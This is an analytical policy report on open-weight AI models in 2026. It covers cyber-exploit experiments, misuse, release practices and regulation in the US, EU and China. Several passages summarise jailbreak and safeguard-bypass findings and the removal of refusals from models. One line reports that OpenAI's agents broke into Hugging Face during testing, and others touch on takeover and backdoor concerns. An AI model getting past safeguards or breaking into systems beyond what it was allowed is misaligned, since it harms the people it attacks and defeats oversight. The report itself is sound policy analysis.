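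By then two newer closed models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had completed Zero Energy. AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had stayed broadly the same while open models had become more capable. Barry used Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks to calculate a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. For misuse, however, the level of ability matters more than the lag. A six-month lag means little while both the open and the closed model fail at an attack, and it offers limited protection once the closed model succeeds.

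### An attack on real software

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested an open-weight model on Mozilla's Firefox browser. Mozilla publishes source code fixes for Firefox before it sends the update to users. During this interval, called the patch gap, an attacker can read a fix, work out which flaw it corrects and attack people who still have the old version.

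The team gave GLM-5.3 only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. The model built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. The team allowed up to 48 hours for each attack, and the fastest took 12 hours.

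Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The team spent more than $100,000 in total, mostly on building a realistic test environment and on earlier experiments, so a criminal starting from nothing would probably need more than $1,000. To attack the most recent versions, the model combined a flaw from the patch gap with an unpublished one. The team reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. Similar attacks on Chrome failed, although the team spent about $100,000 on them too.

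In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that none of the providers that ran GLM-5.3 for them, including Z.ai itself, blocked their work. They had described the task as a security exercise, but say their actions otherwise looked the same as a real attacker's. They also found the model's safeguards weak. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked against Claude with its safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, so their employer benefits from this comparison.

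### The preparation-time argument

AISI argues that the lag gives defenders time to use the most capable closed models to find and fix flaws before similar abilities become available to everyone without the same safeguards. Anthropic followed this reasoning in April 2026 when it released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

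The preparation time can be short. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a cyber range, in three of ten attempts. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten within weeks. GPT-5.5 is closed, but Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published in July, completed the range that same month, less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

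Defenders also need time to distribute the fixes. The Firefox experiment showed that attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep security fixes private until they are ready to release them, and to get them to users faster. They also advise against publishing fixes for several flaws at once if an attacker could combine the flaws. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days to build each attack.

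The argument also depends on who gets early access to the best closed models. The programmer antirez points out that open-source maintainers outside the access programmes cannot find all the flaws they could with those models. Attackers, meanwhile, may get access to leading models or train open ones to find flaws. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may therefore gain little from the months a large company can use to prepare.

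Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match the closed models of late 2026 at some point in 2027, Martin reports.

### Biological weapons

Researchers could test whether open models help beginners make biological weapons by giving similar groups of beginners a harmless laboratory task that requires the same skills. One group would have an open model, another a closed model and a third only the internet. Suppose 15% of the open-model group succeeded, 14% of the closed-model group and 10% of the internet-only group. The open model would have raised the success rate by five percentage points compared with the internet alone, but by only one compared with the closed model.

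Kapoor and colleagues cited two 2024 studies that compared using a language model with using the internet alone. In both, language models did not significantly increase people's access to the information needed for a biological attack. Kapoor's team added that information might not be the main obstacle. Both studies used models far less capable than today's, so they are weak evidence of how much an open model could help with such an attack in 2026.

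Tests of more recent open models have been narrower. OpenAI tested gpt-oss's knowledge of biology, and CAISI tested how readily GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions. Neither measured a beginner's chance of success, so it is hard to estimate risk from the results. Someone who knows almost nothing could still get help from a model that has less knowledge than an expert, but a beginner who cannot carry out a model's instructions or notice its mistakes might get no help even from one that beats experts on written questions.

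### Fraud and malicious variants

Language models can write persuasive messages for fraudsters, but the marginal risk from open models is uncertain because closed models can write them too. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven studies of misuse and found that six had not completed all the steps needed to show marginal risk. One of the six, a 2023 study of spear phishing (sending fraudulent messages tailored to one person), did not consider existing defences or provide evidence of marginal risk. Filters in email services and operating systems can catch such messages whether a person or a model wrote them.

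An open model may still be useful to a fraudster who wants to send thousands of messages, because its developer cannot cut off the fraudster's access. To measure the effect, researchers would need to know which models fraudsters use and how many more people they deceive as a result.

Casper and colleagues also report that people have fine-tuned open language models for malicious tasks. Others have removed the refusals from thousands more models on the Hub. With so many available, such models are easy to find, but their number doesn't measure how many people use them to commit crimes. Some users want fiction with violent scenes or answers to security questions that the original model refused.

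### Misuse of closed models

Criminals and governments also misuse closed models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations and broken into a few. Anthropic detected the campaign from its own records and banned the accounts.

Developers of open models have no such records, so counting documented cases is a poor way to compare the two kinds of model. Misuse of open models usually becomes known only through the victim, the police or a mistake by the attacker. Even a developer that sees every request may miss an attack. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a request to find flaws in a program can look the same whether it comes from an attacker or the program's owner.

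The safeguards on closed models also vary. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful request, in the closed models Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers can fix such weaknesses once they learn about them. Until they do, an open model of similar ability may add little risk, though it would add more compared with a closed model whose safeguards work well.

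### Have attacks increased?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, some commentators predicted severe harm if others got hold of it. The podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states did. In October 2026 Lambert, who has helped build open models, argued that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos Preview's level and that little seemed to have changed more than a month after its weights came out. He expected open models to speed up existing kinds of attack without causing a sudden jump in danger.

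A few weeks later, there was a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures, including one in the software platform GitLab, and more reports of successful hacks. People called it "Black October". In response, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely kept to the earlier view but admitted to being nervous about it. He used the Firefox experiment to show how many conditions an attack must meet. Someone with a working exploit still needs to set up a website and get people to visit it.

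Black October is difficult to interpret as evidence about openness. A rise in disclosures can mean defenders are finding and fixing more flaws, possibly with closed models. A rise in successful attacks would be more worrying, but investigators would still have to work out whether the attackers used AI, which model they used and whether another tool would have worked. Two months is also a short time to judge GLM-5.3, since criminals may need longer to adopt a new tool and victims may not discover a break-in for months.

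### Defensive uses

Defenders can use the same open models as attackers, often with fewer restrictions than a closed provider would impose. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading US models at investigating security incidents and discovering vulnerabilities. The networking company Cisco has released Antares, a family of open-weight models that search code for flaws.

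People disagree about how much open models help defenders. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web. The same article quotes a critic, Papadatos, who considers this overstated. Fasano and colleagues think the release of GLM-5.3 significantly strengthened attackers, but they accept that the model can also help defenders. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models will help attackers or defenders more overall.

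An attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them. But a software developer can search its own code before anyone else sees it, and a fix can protect every user who installs it. Open models are therefore likely to help defenders most in organisations that have the staff to check the models' findings and can update their systems quickly. They are likely to help attackers most against old systems that nobody maintains.

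### Are closed models the greater danger?

Some people think the debate about open models distracts from a more serious danger. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues that the main threat is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors until nobody can contain them. Current open models are not capable enough to start this process and cannot work independently for long enough. Smaller laboratories also lack the computing power to attempt it with them. The models that leading developers use internally are far ahead, and danielms thinks the gap is probably widening. danielms discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models.

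Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* also describes the threat of an AI takeover from open models as limited. As long as the best closed models are about six months ahead and do what their developers intend, they can warn people about dangers from open models and help them prepare. The essay adds that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably follow their developers' intentions, so the closed models might be dangerous themselves.

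These arguments are mainly about losing control of AI systems, and they do little to answer concerns about misuse by people. A criminal needs only a model that is good enough for a particular attack, not the most capable one. But closed development also carries risks. In July, during OpenAI's own testing, the company's agents broke into Hugging Face.

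## Who decides what may be released

The developer usually decides whether to publish a model's weights, but governments have begun to limit that choice. The European Union requires developers to test the most powerful models, and since October 2026 China has required developers to register some releases. In the United States, more than 270 companies and organisations have asked policymakers not to restrict open weights too early. Anthropic wants mandatory tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

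### Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step and can stop if a test goes badly.

| Stage | Who has access | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal tests | The developer's staff | What the model can do after hostile fine-tuning | Attacks the staff do not think of |
| Trusted testers | Government institutes, security companies and other invited groups | Dangers that take specialist or secret knowledge to recognise | Anything that needs more access than the developer grants |
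| API | Customers | How people use the model, and which jailbreaks work | What people could do by changing the weights |
| Weights | Everyone | The effects of tampering by thousands of people | Most private use |

The developer can withdraw the model at any stage before publishing the weights. Months of safe use through an API are only weak evidence that publishing the weights would be safe, because API users know that the developer can read their requests and close their accounts.

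Some developers also set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability above which they won't release a model's weights. OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that even its fine-tuned copy stayed below the company's "High" level. A threshold is most useful if the developer publishes it before testing, because a company that has already paid for a model has a reason to interpret a vague threshold generously.

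According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta's independent board will have the power to approve the company's safety criteria for releases and review whether models meet them. This adds a check on the staff who build the models, though Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, controls most of the shareholder votes that elect the board.

### Eleven days between API and weights

Moonshot AI opened its API for Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. It met that deadline. In October, it again opened the API first for K3.1 Pro and set a deadline of 4 November for the weights.

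The eleven days gave UK AISI and CAISI time for preliminary tests of K3's hacking ability, and hosting companies time to prepare. They also gave Moonshot a short period without competition from those companies. But Moonshot had announced the release date before anyone outside could report results, and outsiders could not fine-tune the model without its weights. The gap could have prevented harm only if Moonshot had been willing to postpone the release.

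A short gap can help defenders whose software updates quickly. Firefox and Chrome update weekly, so eleven days is enough time for at least one update. But a hospital with old equipment may need months to replace a vulnerable program.

Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3 by two weeks for safety work, but researchers at Anthropic still got past the model's safeguards with simple techniques. Developers could make such delays more useful by stating beforehand which results would make them postpone a release.

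### The open letter of July 2026

Kimi K3 alarmed some American officials, who reportedly considered banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, a coalition led by NVIDIA and Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026), responded with a letter titled *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The original version (NVIDIA) had 25 signatories, including Meta, Hugging Face, Mozilla and IBM. The updated version (Microsoft, 2026) has more than 270.

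The signatories' argument runs as follows:

1. Startups, universities and public bodies can build on open models without training their own or paying the highest prices for every task.
2. Competition between developers, hosts and chip makers lowers prices and spreads the benefits of AI.
3. Customers keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier.
4. Open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. But defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.
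5. Closed models can also fail or be misused, in ways outsiders cannot detect. Relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.
6. Policymakers should therefore pay for shared computing power and datasets, avoid "premature restrictions" and base protections on demonstrated harms. They should not treat ordinary distillation as theft.

OpenAI and Google signed the letter within days. OpenAI's signature was surprising because, two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. But a company can oppose premature restrictions and still want restrictions later.

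Anthropic did not sign the letter. A few days after it was published, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He accepted the letter's points about access, customer control and, at least for some uses, competition. But he disputed that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a vaccine campaign takes years.

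The signatories base their safety claim mainly on the history of open-source software, where outsiders find and fix flaws. Outsiders can also find faults in open models, as the research on DeepSeek's censorship showed, but fixes are less effective than in software because an attacker who benefits from a fault can keep the old copy.

Amodei proposes that the US stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, deter industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models before release. The first two measures are mainly meant to prevent an authoritarian government from overtaking the US and using AI for military dominance or repression. He considers open weights irrelevant to that danger, since the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret.

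### Would mandatory testing amount to a ban?

Some critics think Anthropic's proposals would have much the same effect as a ban. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accuses the company of wanting to prohibit everything that makes the models good. Masnick regards distillation as a form of learning and considers it hypocritical for the leading developers to call it theft when they trained on other people's work. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies shape safety rules that keep competitors out.

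The objection is strongest for models with dangerous abilities. People can undo any safeguard in open weights, so an open model with such abilities would fail a test that counted everything an attacker could do by fine-tuning, however well the model refused requests. A rule based on that test would forbid its release but could allow a closed model with the same abilities, because the closed model's developer can monitor users.

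Amodei argues that tests should determine how much extra risk an open model carries and whether anything can reduce it, and points to research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training, which may make open models safer. Someone must still decide what counts as passing. A regulator that looked only at marginal risk might approve a model because similar ones were already available, while one that set an absolute limit might reject it.

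A testing rule with a high threshold would not affect most open models. In June, Anthropic suggested limiting its proposed federal rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments*. Ai2 would be far below both limits. But a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model might also escape the rules, which fits poorly with Amodei's later call to test all sufficiently capable models.

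### The case for American open models

On 10 August, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay arguing that the greatest danger from AI is control by one company or government. He wants everyone to have powerful AI and opposes limits on foreign open models. Instead, he wants American models to become the best and Washington to remove hurdles, including disadvantages over training data, as Nolan (2026) quotes him in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*. Chan and Ortutay (2026) note in the headline of *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company.

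Lambert and Xu (2026) had made a similar case in June, in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*. They call Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and compare open models with Linux, which broke Windows' hold on servers. In their view, the popularity of Chinese models among American startups shows that the US has invested too little in its own open models. They argue that restrictions would leave the rest of the world using China's. They concede that open models near the frontier need monitoring, but say little about what to do if monitoring reveals a serious danger.

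Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, begins with the risks and still opposes a ban. If the US stopped releasing open models, people would use Chinese ones, which may have weaker safeguards. Hedlin proposes three measures:

- The government would promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety, and pay only on delivery.
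- Federal agencies that need customised or self-hosted models would prefer secure American open models to closed ones.
- Closed developers would sell American open developers the right to distil their models.

Hedlin also expects the US to invent safeguards that people cannot easily remove and to share them with China, as it shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. This is the weakest part of the plan, because nobody has built such safeguards for a leading model, and those that exist for other models often make them less useful. The payments could still improve safety if the government refused to pay for models that failed independent tests of tamper resistance.

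Most of the parties would gain commercially from the policies they support.

| Party | Position in 2026 | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Avoid early restrictions on open weights | Sells chips to people who train and run models, and would lose sales if the US blocked exports to China |
| Microsoft | The same | Rents out servers on which customers run many companies' models |
| Meta | Make American open models the best | Earns most of its money from advertising, so free models hurt rivals more than Meta |
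| OpenAI | Signed the letter, but has warned about powerful open models | Sells closed models and publishes some weaker ones |
| Anthropic | Test all sufficiently capable models and curb distillation | Sells only closed models, which open models undercut |
| Lambert and Xu | Support open models at home | Lambert has built open models, and his newsletter business signed the letter |

Hedlin's plan would mainly benefit American open-weight developers, some of which struggle to raise money. Several smaller signatories of the letter also have a direct stake. DoorDash uses Chinese models, and Venice sells access to models that don't refuse requests. Anthropic's opposition to a ban on business use counts somewhat in its favour, because, as Amodei acknowledges, such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition.

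### Power and scientific access

Open weights give customers more power over how they use AI, because those who dislike one host's prices or rules can take the same weights elsewhere. But only a few companies can afford to train a model like Kimi K3, and they can stop publishing weights whenever they like, as Meta did for several months in 2026. The public has more lasting control over a fully open model, because others can learn from its data and code and train a successor, but no fully open model is close to the frontier.

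Open weights also do not stop the strongest companies from pulling ahead. Closed developers can use their best models internally before anyone else sees them and study everything that open developers publish. Zuckerberg's argument is therefore better as a case against a monopoly on selling AI than as a complete answer to the concentration of power.

A testing rule that covered only the most capable models would not affect most experiments that need access to open models' weights, because those experiments use small models. It would hinder researchers who want to study abilities that appear only in large models, because they would depend on the developer for access.

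### When a delay is worth its cost

Irreversibility is a reason to wait, because a developer can publish weights next month but can never take them back. Suppose a release brings benefits worth b per day and the developer delays it by t days. Testing during the delay has a probability p of finding a danger that persuades the developer to keep the weights, and keeping them would then avoid a net harm L. The delay is worthwhile roughly when

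pL > tb.

If a two-week delay has a 2% chance of finding such a danger, the delay is worthwhile only if the harm avoided would outweigh 700 days of the model's benefits (14 / 0.02). A better coding assistant is unlikely to cause that much harm, but a model that might help start a pandemic easily could.

Delaying a release for testing prevents less harm if another developer has already published an equally capable model, and it prevents none if the developer will publish whatever the tests find. So a delay is most valuable for the first open model to reach a dangerous level of capability, and only if its developer is prepared to cancel the release.

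Zuckerberg argues that any policy that slows American releases "even by a month" could let foreign models get ahead. A month matters when the best open model is only about three months behind the best closed one. But a company could delay releasing the weights without delaying its API or its own use of the model. Testing rules also don't explain why American open models trail Chinese ones, since the US had no general requirement to test them before release.

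### Can one country stop a download?

A government can regulate the developers, hosts, cloud companies and businesses within its borders. The US could order Hugging Face, which is based in New York, to remove a model by the Chinese company Moonshot from the Hub. Moonshot could then offer the files from a server in China, and people who already had them could share copies, as happened with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

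Such a rule would still change what law-abiding companies use, since few would risk a lawsuit to save on API fees. It would do little against criminals. Amodei makes this point about a ban on American businesses using Chinese models, writing that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

Controls on developers reach further because they apply before any copies exist. But a country that restrains only its own developers cannot stop its citizens from downloading a similar model from abroad. Amodei concludes that testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible, since they threaten China too. Hedlin adds that the US would negotiate more credibly if it had leading open models, because both countries would then be accepting comparable limits.

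### European law

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) gives open-source models a partial exemption. Developers of general-purpose models must normally write technical documentation for regulators and information for companies that build on the model. They are exempt from these requirements if they release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and publish its weights and details of its architecture and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, but they don't have to release the data itself.

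The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can designate others. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer does not need the Commission's permission to publish the model.

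A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. For Olmo 3 32B, with about 5.7 trillion tokens, C is about 1.1 × 10²⁴, roughly a tenth of the threshold. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, so it would cross the threshold after 16 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion, which makes it likely that K3 crossed it too.

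A model may also lose the exemption if its licence limits commercial use. The Commission's guidelines from July 2025 exclude licences that require a separate commercial agreement for certain uses, so K3's revenue threshold would probably disqualify it even if it were smaller. The guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as its developer only if the change takes more than a third of the original training compute, and removing a model's refusals takes far less.

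The EU AI Act covers models offered in the EU, including as downloads, wherever the developer is based. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026 and can order them to withdraw a model. It would have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no European business.

### American policy since 2024

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president, recommended monitoring open-weight models instead of restricting them. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence about risks, compare it with agreed warning signs, and act if the risks grew, possibly by limiting access to the weights.

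The government then moved towards promoting open models. An export rule from the last days of the Biden administration covered the weights of the most powerful closed models but not published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025 and, in its AI Action Plan that July, encouraged American companies to publish open models. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi resemble the monitoring that NTIA had in mind, but the government has not adopted public warning signs that would trigger restrictions. Open models have become so much better at hacking since 2024 that NTIA's conclusion about the evidence needs revisiting.

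After Kimi K3 appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against foreign developers that "steal" from American ones through distillation. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill in Congress that would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

### The House chairs' report on Chinese models

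On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation that examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They found that American companies choose Chinese models because the models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best.

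The chairs compare this with the spread of equipment from the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. Small carriers kept buying the equipment after a House committee warned about it in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs expect AI models to be even harder to trace, because companies can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products.

The comparison has limits. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the US, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. Their copies would keep working if Alibaba disappeared, and they could switch to another model without replacing equipment, though the chairs say this can take months. The companies depend on China more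 for future models, which may have stricter licences or not be released at all.

The chairs' concern about hidden behaviour is harder to address, because a company can test its copy's answers to questions about Taiwan, but no known test can rule out a backdoor. That is also true of American open-weight models, although a company may have more reason to trust their developers.

They also cite break-ins at several South Korean financial institutions in September and October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If so, the model was misused, but limits on what American companies run would not have prevented it.

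*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the 12 recommendations. The chairs want an American open-weight initiative, systematic tests of Chinese models and a ban on using them in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. They also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The ban would depend on that list, and suppliers may struggle to compile it because many models on the Hub lack reliable labels or cards. The recommendations have no legal force unless Congress or the government adopts them.

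### China's draft export rules

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted technology exports. Public comments closed on 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before transferring a listed technology abroad or licensing it for use there.

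The draft would restrict a large model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten most capable models. Kimi K3 exceeds the size limit with 2.8 trillion parameters, though by the estimate above it would need 160 trillion training tokens to reach the compute limit. The draft would also ban exports of models of any size trained on what China classes as core national data.

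China's revised export rules would not cover technology already made public through an open-source release or a paper. For new open-source releases of restricted technology, the Xinhua reporters 谢 and 黄 (2026) explain in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* that the Ministry of Commerce promises an automatic licence, approved almost as soon as the company applies. Foreign customers could keep using Chinese models through APIs, websites and apps, but installing a restricted, unpublished model on servers abroad would count as an export.

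The rules would therefore be stricter for closed models in some respects. *跑不了了，中国"AI禁令"震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in a Chinese news magazine, gives the example of Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. That model has more than 2 trillion parameters but cannot use the public-domain exemption because its weights are secret. DeepSeek V4-Pro is below the size limit and ranks among the top ten, but its weights are already public.

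*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a report by a social media account affiliated with state television that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, while the registration rule was in force. The rules have not stopped major open releases so far, but they give the government advance notice of exports, and it could later delay or refuse approval.
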